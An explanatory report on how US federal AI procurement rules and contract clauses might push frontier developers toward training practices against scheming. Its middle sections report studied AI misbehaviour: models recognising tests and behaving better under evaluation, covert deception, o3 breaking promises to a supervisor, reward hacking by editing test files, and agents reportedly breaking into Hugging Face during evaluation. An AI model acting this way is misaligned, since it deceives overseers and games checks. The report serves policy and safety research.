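# Government purchasing conditions and the training of frontier AI models

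## How does a government buy an AI model, and where can a contract touch its training?

Government procurement is how public bodies buy goods and services from private suppliers. Each purchase is made under a contract, which usually covers much more than price and delivery. For example, a company that sells ordinary commercial goods to a US federal agency also agrees to follow federal rules on kickbacks, lobbying and working hours. A procurement condition is any requirement that a supplier must meet to win a government contract, keep it or be paid under it.

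Federal agencies now buy access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The government might be able to use purchasing conditions to influence how these companies train their models. The main worry behind this idea is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend while appearing to comply. Some training practices might make scheming less likely, but they can be expensive or make models less capable. A large customer could in principle make these practices worth adopting.

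### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called weights. Training sets these weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer has the network repeatedly predict what comes next in a very large body of text and other data, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. A system card is a developer's published account of a model and its tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes the training data only in general terms: public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. A buyer therefore learns little from it about what the developer included or excluded.

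Pretraining produces a network that can continue almost any document but makes a poor assistant. Post-training is everything the developer does to the weights afterwards. The developer may show the network examples of good answers, and then usually uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the attempts, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to techniques that developers apply after initial training.

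Reinforcement learning also offers one of the simpler explanations for how scheming could arise. The algorithm strengthens whatever earns a high score. If a model gets a high score by misleading the grader, training strengthens the misleading behaviour along with everything else that went into the attempt.

Developers test a model during training and again before release, and can use the results to decide who gets it. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview's capabilities had grown so much that it kept the model from general sale and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Good results on a test for scheming are weaker evidence than good results on a test of a car's brakes, because a scheming model would have reason to behave well whenever it detected a test. Bengio and colleagues report that some models can already tell evaluation from deployment and alter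 their behaviour accordingly. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations largely separated the two situations, with only modest effects on behaviour seen so far.

A developer may skip a safety practice it believes would help because adopting it alone would put the company at a disadvantage. Suppose the practice adds a month to training. If every frontier developer adopts it, all their models arrive a month later and nobody loses customers over it. If only one does, that company has the weaker product for a month, while much of the benefit, a lower chance of a dangerous model, goes to others. Each company may therefore want everyone to adopt the practice and still decline to go first. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's briefing on the report of the same name, describes a similar trade-off between speed to market and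 thorough safety testing. The argument applies only to practices that put a developer at a disadvantage. Plenty of safety work also makes a product more reliable, and developers do that work without outside pressure.

### One purchase from solicitation to termination

If a federal agency wants a chat assistant for its staff, the main rulebook is the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which covers purchases by all executive agencies. The FAR's rewritten first part, in the Department of Energy's *Federal Acquisition Regulations System* (2025), lists the four officials who jointly issue the regulation as the FAR Council: the Administrator for Federal Procurement Policy, the Secretary of Defense and the heads of NASA and the General Services Administration (GSA). GSA runs government-wide purchasing contracts and, like other agencies, has its own supplement to the FAR.

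The agency begins with a solicitation, a document that describes what it wants, how it will compare offers and which clauses the contract will contain. A developer that dislikes a clause can object to it, raise its price or decline to bid. After the agency compares the offers, a contracting officer signs the award. Only contracting officers may sign, administer or terminate contracts for the government, and the FAR gives them wide latitude. A White House memo directing agencies to demand something of AI suppliers therefore has little direct effect on a supplier until a contracting officer writes the demand into a contract.

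Agencies can often buy faster by placing an order under GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a standing catalogue of contracts that GSA has already negotiated. When GSA adds a clause to the Schedule, that clause can enter many contracts at once. GSA planned to add its new clause on large language models in an update on November 6, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

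New clauses normally go through formal rulemaking, with a published proposal and public comment. A deviation, which is an authorised departure from the regulations, is quicker. An individual deviation affects one contract action, and a class deviation affects more than one. An agency that wants its own class deviation from the FAR generally needs the FAR Council's approval, but it may go ahead if the Council doesn't answer within five business days. Much of federal purchasing is currently done under class deviations. George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) describes the most comprehensive rewrite of the FAR in over 40 years, which agencies have put into effect through class deviations while the formal rulemaking continues.

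GSA also issued its AI clause as a class deviation from its own supplement. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that officers could use the clause immediately, before its October 19 effective date, and that it stays in force until GSA rescinds it or completes a rulemaking. But developers plan training many months ahead, and a clause that one agency can withdraw by memo gives them little reason to change those plans.

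After the award, the standard terms in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2023) govern contracts for commercial products and services. The government may inspect or test whatever the contractor tenders for acceptance. If the item doesn't meet the contract's requirements, the agency can demand repair, replacement or a lower price, and it pays for what it accepts. At acceptance, the agency relies heavily on the contractor's own assurances, as SamSearch's *FAR 12.402—Acceptance* explains.

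These terms suit laptops but leave a large gap for AI training, because the basic clause lets the government inspect the delivered item but not visit the place where the supplier made it. A variant of the clause for contracts that pay by the hour does let officials inspect the plants of the contractor and its subcontractors, but a subscription to a chat assistant is not that sort of contract. Unless the agency negotiates something extra, it can test the finished model but has no standing right to examine the training run.

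The agency may also terminate the contract, either for cause if the contractor breaks any of its terms, or for the agency's own convenience without a breach. If it terminates for convenience, it pays for the share of work already done plus reasonable charges that result from the termination. Losing government business is a real risk for AI suppliers. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that in early 2026 the federal government ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company's dispute with the Pentagon, which reportedly wanted to use its model for "all lawful purposes".

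Changing the terms midway is harder than ending the contract, because the standard clause allows changes only by written agreement of both parties. A condition about pretraining can also influence only a later model, because the developer has usually finished training the model on offer by the time an agency publishes its solicitation. Agencies know that models improve quickly. Bennet (2026), in *GSA, NASA, DOT Officials Share New AI Procurement Strategies*, quotes a Transportation Department adviser who says model capabilities double roughly every seven months.

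### Three routes from the developer to the agency

In the easy case, the agency buys directly from the developer, so a clause about training binds the company that trains the model.

Agencies often buy a model from the cloud provider that hosts it or from a reseller. The company that signs the contract, called the prime contractor, may then have no influence over training. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the first public draft of the AI clause, defined "Contractor" as the entity in direct contract with GSA. If that entity is a reseller, a duty to train a model in a particular way falls on a company that does not train models.

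The usual remedy is flowdown, a duty on the prime contractor to impose a clause on its subcontractors. GSA's June 2026 draft required contractors to pass its requirements down the whole supply chain, including to developers with no part in the prime contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). For this purpose, the draft defined four roles, according to the law firm Alston & Bird: developer, system operator, system integrator and service provider. GSA dropped those roles from the final version. Flowdown now covers subcontractors that do AI design, development, deployment or operation, but the final text defines a subcontractor as a firm that handles government data. A developer that licenses its weights to a cloud host and never handles an agency's data appears to fall outside that definition, even though it alone decides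 how to train the model.

The remaining route is to buy a model as part of another product, such as a word processor or a case-management system. The agency may not think of this as buying AI. Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) finds that US state governments acquire AI both through separate purchases and through renewals of broader technology contracts that now include AI features. GSA's June draft exempted models embedded in common commercial products, but the final clause covers document and productivity tools in which the language model is a material feature. Each company between the agency and the developer has to want the condition enough to pass it on.

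### What a condition can govern

A performance requirement is a condition on what the finished product does. An agency might require a model to refuse a given class of dangerous requests in 99 percent of test cases. The agency can run the test itself, and the supplier can choose how to reach that figure. GSA's clause allows this kind of check by reserving the government's right to run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness and safety.

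A process requirement is a condition on how the supplier makes the product, such as a rule that the developer keep a certain kind of data out of pretraining. GSA's clause slightly resembles one because it requires the contractor to use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model so that it answers factual questions accurately and objectively. But the clause specifies a result and leaves the method to the developer.

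Other conditions concern the supplier's conduct, regardless of what it sells. Under the same clause, a contractor must report a material violation to the contracting officer within 72 hours. A government could go further and require every AI supplier to protect employees who report safety problems. This might affect training indirectly by making it harder for a company to hide what it does.

For most goods, buyers do well to prefer performance requirements, which are easier to check and leave suppliers room to find cheaper methods. Scheming is an exception, because a model that can recognise a test and behave well for its duration may pass whether or not its training was sound. The buyer then has more reason to care about the training process, but standard commercial terms give the buyer no right to inspect it.

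A purchasing condition may cover only the copy that the government uses, or every model the company sells. Developers already sell one model in different forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of a single model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, which Mythos lacks. A government could therefore get different safeguards in its own copy without changing anyone else's.

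Some conditions necessarily apply across a whole company. PubK, a news service on government contracts, reports that GSA's June draft prohibited the use of government data for training models. A developer can comply only by keeping that data out of all its training. This is a small burden, because the developer would not have had the data without the contract.

### The chain from clause to training

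For government purchasing to change how companies train frontier models in general, five conditions must all hold. Even if each has an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is only about one in three.

1. **The buyer asks.** Somebody in government has to know which practice to request and write it into a solicitation. Contracts at state level suggest how rarely this happens by default. In the Federation of American Scientists' analysis of AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah, 77 percent of provisions were standard boilerplate and 2.4 percent dealt with fairness and accountability.

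2. **The law allows it.** An agency's purchasing powers have limits, among them a general federal preference for buying commercial products on commercial terms.

3. **The developer accepts.** A company will agree if it expects the government's business, with whatever prestige and follow-on sales come with it, to be worth more than the practice costs. It can refuse. The Anthropic dispute shows that a frontier developer may resist a term even with its whole federal business at stake.

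4. **Somebody can check compliance.** Without inspection rights, the agency has to rely on attestation, a supplier's signed statement that it meets a requirement. Even that is not automatic, because the FAR may not require a certification from a contractor unless a federal statute on certifications permits it.

5. **The change reaches models sold to others.** A developer that accepts a condition will look for the cheapest way to meet it, and sometimes that is a separate government version.

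The third and fifth links are in tension. A developer can limit a safeguard outside the model's weights to one customer at little cost, and with more effort it can post-train a separate version from the same pretrained network. A second pretraining run would cost roughly as much as the first, so a developer that accepted a condition on pretraining would probably apply it to everything built on that run. Developers therefore have the most reason to refuse the conditions that are most likely to spread to other customers' models.

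## Which training practices against scheming could a buyer ask for?

An agency that wants to make scheming less likely has to name something a developer can do. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests five candidates:

- training a model to reason from an explicit rule against covert action
- removing or repairing training tasks that reward cheating
- keeping rewards off the model's written reasoning
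- filtering the training data
- keeping records of what training rewarded

The explicit rule has the most direct evidence, a before-and-after test on two frontier models, and even that is hard to interpret.

### Training on an explicit rule

OpenAI ran the test with Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models for scheming. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the researchers used covert actions, meaning the deliberate withholding or distortion of information that matters to the task, as a stand-in for scheming. They trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to read a short list of rules and reason about it before acting. One rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception, and another requires the model to refuse and alert someone if it cannot obey the rest.

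The researchers chose this method, called deliberative alignment, because punishment alone could backfire. A model that loses points whenever a grader catches it deceiving may learn to deceive more carefully. They hoped a model reasoning from a general principle would also apply it in situations that training never covered. Different researchers independently built 26 evaluations with more than 180 scenarios to test this. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

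The improvement was much smaller on conversations that resemble ordinary ChatGPT use, where deception fell from 31.4 to 14.2 percent. In these conversations, a model might say it has fixed a user's code when it hasn't. OpenAI cautions that the two sets of figures come from different methods, and it does not fully understand why the drop was smaller.

One possible reason is that the models recognised the tests. When the researchers edited a model's written reasoning to remove remarks about being tested, it took more covert actions, and when they inserted such remarks, it took fewer. The anti-scheming training also made models more aware of being tested, so some of the thirtyfold improvement may come from models recognising tests more often. Ordinary training can also increase this awareness. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports that about three more weeks of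 reinforcement learning roughly doubled how often an open model mentioned being evaluated.

Developers can apply deliberative alignment to an existing model, so it should cost far less than a new pretraining run. Under its rules, the model must assume a violation when it is unsure, which could make it refuse legitimate work. An agency could require the method in one sentence, but a developer could then comply with weak rules and very little training.

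OpenAI has also tried a rival method, which rewards traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction) in realistic scenarios. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) replicated the main results on one small open model but got much weaker results on others. A buyer who named either method in a contract would be choosing between them very early.

### Repairing tasks that reward cheating

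Developers often train models on programming tasks and score the solutions with automatic tests. A model that can edit the test files can get full marks without solving the problem. This is reward hacking, getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The developer can lock the files, write a better grader or drop the task.

The larger worry is that training also teaches a more general habit of working out what the grader wants and doing it. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this habit, called reward-seeking, from reward hacking. A reward-seeking model might leave the test files alone because it expects the grader to notice tampering, but it may cheat when it expects no one to check.

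Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether reinforcement learning strengthens reward-seeking. They took saved versions of o3 from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The difference between the two copies' behavior indicates how far the model follows the grader.

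In the main honesty test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish the job. Early in the training run, the copy that had learned the grader rewards completion broke its promise 40 percent of the time, against 24 percent for the other copy. Late in the run, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, though nobody designed the training to teach dishonesty. It also grew for harmless coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, but the rise was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

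Training on tasks with loopholes seems to strengthen a model's tendency to follow the grader's preference. Højmark and colleagues ran the coding-style test on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on tasks that rewarded editing the test files. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* also reports wider misalignment in open models that learned to cheat.

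These results might not generalise. The o3 finding comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced the habit, or the method may have needed more tuning. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents extensively, and they warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret. It is also unclear how much safety training helps afterwards. A researcher commenting on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* judged that such training had not completely undone a model's reasoning about reward, and could not say how much of that reasoning it had only masked.

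*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology to help explain why a habit can spread when no grader is designed to reward it. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in a trait's average level as the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. In reinforcement learning, a model's attempts correspond to organisms, and their scores determine which kinds of attempt become more common.

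Suppose 10 percent of a model's attempts involve cheating. Cheating attempts score 1 on average, honest ones score 0.5, and each round of training makes attempts more common in proportion to their scores. Cheating then rises to about 18 percent of attempts after one round and 31 percent after two. If no attempt involves cheating at the start, the share stays at zero because training has nothing to strengthen. The paper's simulation showed the same pattern. A trait that was not part of the reward became more common when it was correlated with high scores, but it could not do so if no output displayed it.

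*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), from Apollo Research with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Task variety may be one such pressure. The toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that reinforcement learning on more diverse tasks makes reward-seeking more likely, and that enough diversity can make it dominant even if the AI model rarely reasons about reward at the start.

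If that hypothesis is right, it creates a problem for buyers, because varied training is presumably part of what makes a model useful. Developers would therefore have good reason to refuse a condition that restricted variety. Asking them to repair tasks is more realistic, because repairs weaken the link between cheating and reward while keeping the variety.

But repairs probably won't remove reward-seeking, since a model can also learn to seek high scores from a flawless grader. Meinke cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Training had surely never rewarded that particular act, and Meinke attributes the break-in to a general pursuit of high scores.

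Fixing training tasks that reward cheating mainly takes skilled labour, because somebody has to examine a very large collection of tasks and graders. Developers already have a commercial reason to do some of this, since customers dislike models that fake their results. A contract could require a developer to search for tasks that reward cheating and act on what it finds, though it could not sensibly demand that no such task ever exist. It should leave the developer some choice of remedy. One option is to tell the model during training that a shortcut is allowed, so that taking it is no longer disobedient. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy that can still have bad effects elsewhere.

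### Keeping rewards off written reasoning

Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can read this reasoning for signs of deception, which they sometimes found in the o3 experiments. In one case the model wrote that its plan was "explicit deception" and then carried it out.

A developer that sees a model planning to deceive in its written reasoning may want to penalise that reasoning. Training would then reinforce any change that avoids the penalty. The model might stop planning to deceive, or it might only stop writing the plan down, and a grader that reads only the text cannot tell which has happened. OpenAI argues that reading a model's reasoning reveals its goals only if training puts no pressure on that reasoning, and urges developers to preserve its transparency. The proposed practice is therefore to score only the model's actions, not the reasoning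 it writes beforehand.

This protects a source of evidence, but it doesn't make a model honest, and the evidence is incomplete because a model can act on what it has learned about graders without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in around 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading.

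A complete ban on rewarding reasoning could also block useful work. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* reports experiments with the Qwen2.5 models in which rewarding only correct answers did not reliably make the reasoning affect the answer. Adding a reward for reasoning that affected the answer fixed this without reducing accuracy. Protecting written reasoning is less useful if it has little to do with a model's decisions.

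A buyer could ask that no grader use a model's reasoning text when it scores an attempt, apart from listed exceptions. The practice is fairly easy to specify and takes little computing, though the developer gives up a convenient way to make reasoning shorter, tidier or more useful. The wording needs care because a broader ban on any training that shapes reasoning would forbid deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about a set of rules.

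### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to keep unwanted tendencies from forming. It might remove from the pretraining data stories about deceptive AI systems or detailed accounts of how researchers test for scheming. If the model then rarely produces scheming-like behaviour, reinforcement learning has less of it to strengthen. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses a simple model to explore how a model's properties before heavy reinforcement learning affect the result.

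The o3 experiments give this idea some indirect support, because training on documents about what graders want changed the model's honesty. But the researchers left ordinary text out of this training to make the new information more prominent. A small number of similar documents in a huge pretraining collection could have much less influence.

Filtering pretraining data would also miss whatever the model learns later, so a filter aimed at test recognition would have to cover post-training data as well. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports that the model mentioned being evaluated only about 1 percent of the time during pretraining. Training on example answers raised the rate substantially, training on preferences between answers brought it back down, and reinforcement learning raised it again.

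Filtering could have the greatest drawbacks of the five practices. If it covers pretraining, the developer has to wait for the next run, and a filter that removes too much could leave the model without knowledge of AI safety research, which many users want help with. If a buyer wrote only "exclude documents about AI deception", the developer wouldn't know whether that covers a novel, a news report or a textbook chapter. A usable requirement would have to define the category and limit how many mistakes the filter may make.

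### Recording what training rewarded

A developer could keep the training tasks, the graders' code and instructions, samples of high-scoring attempts, and saved versions of the model from several points in training. These records let someone trace a bad behavior to the tasks that strengthened it, or discover that a grader was rewarding something nobody intended, although keeping them doesn't by itself change the model.

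Much of the research in this section depended on such material. Højmark and colleagues could compare early and late training only because OpenAI had kept four versions of o3 from the run, and outsiders could study Olmo because its developer published intermediate versions. For OpenAI's work on beneficial traits, Samyani and Jozdien had to build their own data and scenarios because OpenAI's were not public, which makes their weaker results harder to interpret. In the companion post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues recommend auditing saved versions during training instead of waiting until after release.

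Storing training records would probably cost little compared with the training run. Developers would worry more about disclosure, since tasks and graders are valuable trade secrets. A contract can require the developer to keep specified records for a fixed period and to disclose them only in defined circumstances, such as a serious incident. Record keeping is the easiest of the five practices to specify because the buyer can list the files it wants kept.

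### Should a buyer name a practice at all?

Vague duties change little, so a buyer has reason to name a specific training practice. A developer told to take "reasonable steps" against scheming can point to almost anything it already does. Requiring good test scores instead is a poor substitute if models recognise tests, because they may behave differently when tested. Naming a practice that binds every supplier also means that none has to adopt it before its competitors do.

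The objection to requiring a particular method is that it may prove useless or harmful. Højmark and colleagues argue that alignment training may only update what a model expects graders to reward. Required anti-scheming training could then produce excellent test results without removing the tendency to scheme, and the agency might give the model more freedom because of those results. The research also changes faster than contracts do. An agency that wrote deliberative alignment into its contracts in late 2025 would have done so before the reward-seeking results of July 2026 raised new doubts about what such training teaches.

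This objection is stronger against some practices than others. Developers who don't base rewards on a model's written reasoning lose some convenience if the precaution proves unnecessary, and they can change course in their next model. If penalising suspicious reasoning proves a mistake, they may have lost their best view of what the model was doing. A mandatory filter or training method is riskier, because an error could affect a whole generation of models and take money away from better ideas.

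An agency could begin by asking developers to disclose their training practices and keep records of them. It could ask whether any grader scored the model's reasoning, how the developer searched for tasks that reward cheating, and what it did about the ones it found. The answers would show which practices are already common, and the records would help researchers find out which ones work. The agency could require a practice once there was better evidence that it works.

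A company required to disclose its practices can truthfully report that it does nothing and lose no business, unless the agency considers the answer when choosing a supplier. The company may also search less carefully for cheating if every discovery counts against it, so the agency would have to give credit for finding and fixing problems. Even so, records and disclosure are the best place to start on current evidence, along with a narrow rule on written reasoning that allows exceptions. A duty to look for faulty tasks could reasonably come next. The evidence for deliberative alignment and data filtering is not yet strong enough to justify requiring either.

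| Practice | Evidence | Cost | Ease of specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an explicit rule | Covert actions fell about thirtyfold in tests, but test recognition may explain part of the fall | Moderate: extra post-training and possibly more refusals | Easy to name, hard to specify well |
| Repairing tasks that reward cheating | Models trained on such tasks followed the grader more; repairs may not remove reward-seeking | Moderate: skilled review of many tasks | Medium: a duty to search and fix works better than a guarantee |
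| Keeping rewards off written reasoning | Written reasoning has revealed deception, but some rewards on reasoning may be useful | Low in computing; developers lose a training tool | Fairly easy, with listed exceptions |
| Filtering training data | Indirect: documents can change behaviour, and reinforcement learning builds on existing tendencies | High if it covers pretraining | Hard: the category and error rate need definitions |
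| Recording what was rewarded | Does not change a model directly; saved versions made key studies possible | Low to moderate: storage and protection of trade secrets | Easy: the buyer can list the records |

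## Do the federal AI purchasing memos of 2024 and 2025 reach training?

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues purchasing policy to federal agencies, published two pairs of AI memos in 2024 and 2025, each with one memo on how agencies use AI and one on how they buy it. Under the Biden administration's pair, when an agency bought a general-purpose AI system for wide use, the contract had to require the vendor to try to remove known child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images from its training data. The Trump administration dropped that requirement in April 2025. Its replacement memos cover government data, disclosure and performance, and leave training methods almost entirely to developers.

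### Two memos from each administration

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), issued on March 28, 2024, covers AI that agencies develop, buy or use. Its strictest rules apply to systems whose output is a main basis for decisions about people's rights or safety, such as who gets housing or insurance. Agencies had to assess and test these systems by December 1, 2024, or stop using them, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver. The memo's provisions on purchasing are only recommendations.

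OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), or M-24-18, went further and listed terms for agencies to put in their contracts. For example, agencies had to require vendors to report serious AI incidents promptly, to the greatest extent practicable. The memo is dated September 24, 2024, and OMB released it on October 3, according to the White House's *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024). The memo's rules took effect on December 1 for AI that affects rights or safety, and applied to solicitations from March 23, 2025, for other purchases.

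On April 3, 2025, OMB replaced both memos. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. It merged the old rights and safety categories into a single "high-impact" category and gave agencies a year to put minimum safeguards in place. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, covers how agencies buy AI. It applies to solicitations issued from September 30, 2025, 180 days after the memo's date, and to contract renewals after that point.

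M-24-18, the 2024 purchasing memo, covered ordinary new solicitations for only 11 days before OMB rescinded it. For almost six months after that, neither it nor the 2025 memo covered new solicitations.

All four memos instruct agencies, not developers, and a footnote in M-24-18 disclaims any "rights or obligations for contractors". Which provisions end up in a contract therefore depends largely on whether the memo uses "must", "should" or "may consider".

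| Type of provision | M-24-10 (use, 2024) | M-24-18 (purchasing, 2024) | M-25-21 (use, 2025) | M-25-22 (purchasing, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on training with government data | Agencies should consider a ban without permission | Contracts should contain a permanent ban | Contracts should bar it without permission | Contracts need a permanent ban for non-public data, absent consent |
| Documentation of training | Required for data behind AI that affects rights or safety | Required for general-purpose generative AI; training logs optional | Data summary required for high-impact AI | Encouraged; some required for high-impact AI |
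| Testing of the finished system | Required for AI that affects rights or safety | Contracts must allow it for AI that affects rights or safety; red-teaming records for general-purpose AI | Required for high-impact AI | Required where practicable; contracts must allow continued testing |
| Instructions on how to train | Vendors should not train on test data | Vendors must try to filter known abuse images | Vendors should not train on test data; preference for models built with less data | None |

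### Government data

The ban on training with government data remained in place after the change of administration. Under M-25-22, contracts must include terms on data use, and agency procedures should ensure that these terms permanently bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. The ban covers both what officials type in and what the model returns.

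The ban limits training, but a developer can easily comply by keeping government conversations out of its training data, and can otherwise train as it likes. The ban has no particular connection to scheming.

### Documentation

The two administrations differed most on documentation. The strongest rules in M-24-18 applied to what OMB called "general use enterprise-wide generative AI". The term meant a widely applicable system, such as a chat assistant, that an agency buys for more than one office without knowing every use in advance. Most direct purchases of frontier models for office staff would fit that description.

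For these purchases, agencies had to make vendors document how they trained and evaluated the system, including relevant information about the data, the people who prepared it, the computing power and the model's architecture. A footnote suggested further details, such as how the vendor filtered the data and how long training took. Contracts also had to address disclosure of copyrighted material in the training data.

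A separate passage on cybersecurity said agencies could consider requesting training logs, so that the training "can be reproduced or verified if needed". An agency is unlikely to repeat a frontier training run because it would cost far too much, but the logs could help an inspector check a developer's claims about its training.

These provisions come close to the record keeping that would help researchers trace how scheming arises, but the lists of suggested records don't mention graders or rewards. A developer could have supplied a long account of its data and computing while saying little about what reinforcement learning had rewarded. The general duty to document training was broad enough to cover rewards, but an agency would have had to know to ask about them.

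M-25-22 replaced the duty with encouragement to prioritise, where appropriate, documentation that helps agencies understand a system and track its performance. A footnote suggests that agencies could favour vendors with good records of decisions about "foundational model development". The stated purpose is to make it easier to change suppliers. The 2024 memo contained the same suggestion.

High-impact AI still carries stronger duties. M-25-21 requires an agency's assessment of such a system to summarise the data behind it and describe how that data was collected and prepared, and M-25-22 says agencies should require enough information from vendors to complete the assessment. These duties would usually not apply to a chat assistant that drafts emails, because its output is not a main basis for decisions about anyone's rights or safety. Even for high-impact AI, the summary need not explain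 how the developer scored the model's behaviour.

### Testing

Both administrations wanted agencies to test the AI they buy. Under M-25-22, agencies must test proposed products before choosing one, as far as practicable, and contracts must let them keep evaluating the product afterwards. For an independent evaluation, an agency must choose its own test data, which should resemble real use and stay hidden from the vendor. If an agency can't see a high-impact system's code, data or underlying model, M-25-21 lets it query the service and study the answers.

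Hiding the test data stops a developer from training on the answers, but a model can still detect that it is being tested, which is the bigger problem when testing for scheming.

The 2024 memos came somewhat closer to the problem. M-24-10 encouraged agencies to ask for the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and listed deceptive outputs among the risks. M-24-18 made red-teaming records a contract requirement for general-purpose generative AI. It encouraged agencies to have these records cover several categories of risk, one of which has a footnote mentioning "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems". Agencies could have used that wording to ask for scheming tests, but they were not required to. M-25-22 has no comparable list.

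The purchasing memos also suggest that agencies could require a vendor to meet performance standards before it releases a new version, or to return to the previous version if the new one fails. Such terms give a developer a reason to train for better test results without telling it how to do so.

### Instructions on how to train

The clearest training instruction is the filtering rule in M-24-18. Contracts for general-purpose generative AI had to require vendors to make "best efforts" to remove known child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images from their training data. The memo suggested comparing the data with a database kept by the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

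This was a process requirement, so an agency could not satisfy it merely by testing whether the finished model refused to produce such images. A filter on pretraining data would probably have affected the developer's commercial models too.

It is still a weak precedent for a rule against scheming. Developers can use a database of known images as a fairly precise list of what to remove, but there is no agreed list of documents that might teach a model to deceive its developers. Possessing child sexual abuse material is also a crime, so developers already had a strong reason to filter it out. The rule shows that OMB was willing to put a condition on training data into contracts, but it is little evidence of whether developers would accept a costly condition that they had no other reason to follow.

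M-24-18 also said that agencies buying systems that recognise faces or fingerprints should have contract terms to verify that vendors did not train the systems on unlawfully collected data. It said agencies should also consider requiring vendors to correct unwanted behaviour, with retraining as one possible remedy. M-25-22 still encourages agencies to require correction but doesn't mention retraining.

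Both memos on AI use, M-24-10 and M-25-21, recommend that agencies check that vendors have not trained directly on known test data, although in the 2025 memo OMB only encourages the check "where practicable". A model that has memorised the answers may score well and then fail in practice. The same reasoning would support keeping tests for scheming out of training data, but the memos don't make that connection.

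M-25-21 also says agency policies should, where possible, favour models "built with less data" that need less computing power and are easier to explain. This concerns how developers make models, but it operates through which products agencies choose. It has not kept agencies from buying frontier models, which need enormous amounts of data and computing power.

### Exempt systems and products

All four memos exclude AI in national security systems, a legal category that broadly covers systems for intelligence work, military command and weapons. The purchasing memos also exempt the intelligence agencies entirely. The rules otherwise apply to military departments, so they could cover a chat assistant for routine army paperwork but not a model inside a weapons system. The memos therefore leave out some of the uses in which a scheming model could do the most harm. Other policies govern those systems.

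The two purchasing memos also exclude common commercial products with AI embedded in them. An agency should ask whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes apart from AI. A standard word processor that suggests text would probably be exempt, but the rules would probably apply if the agency bought it mainly for its AI features. They would also cover a frontier chat assistant, despite its wide availability, because AI is its main purpose.

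The rules could thus cover a frontier model in one product but not in another. M-24-18 narrowed this gap by covering general-purpose generative AI that a vendor supplied through a larger contract, such as one for cloud services. M-25-22 dropped that category.

### Do the current memos govern training?

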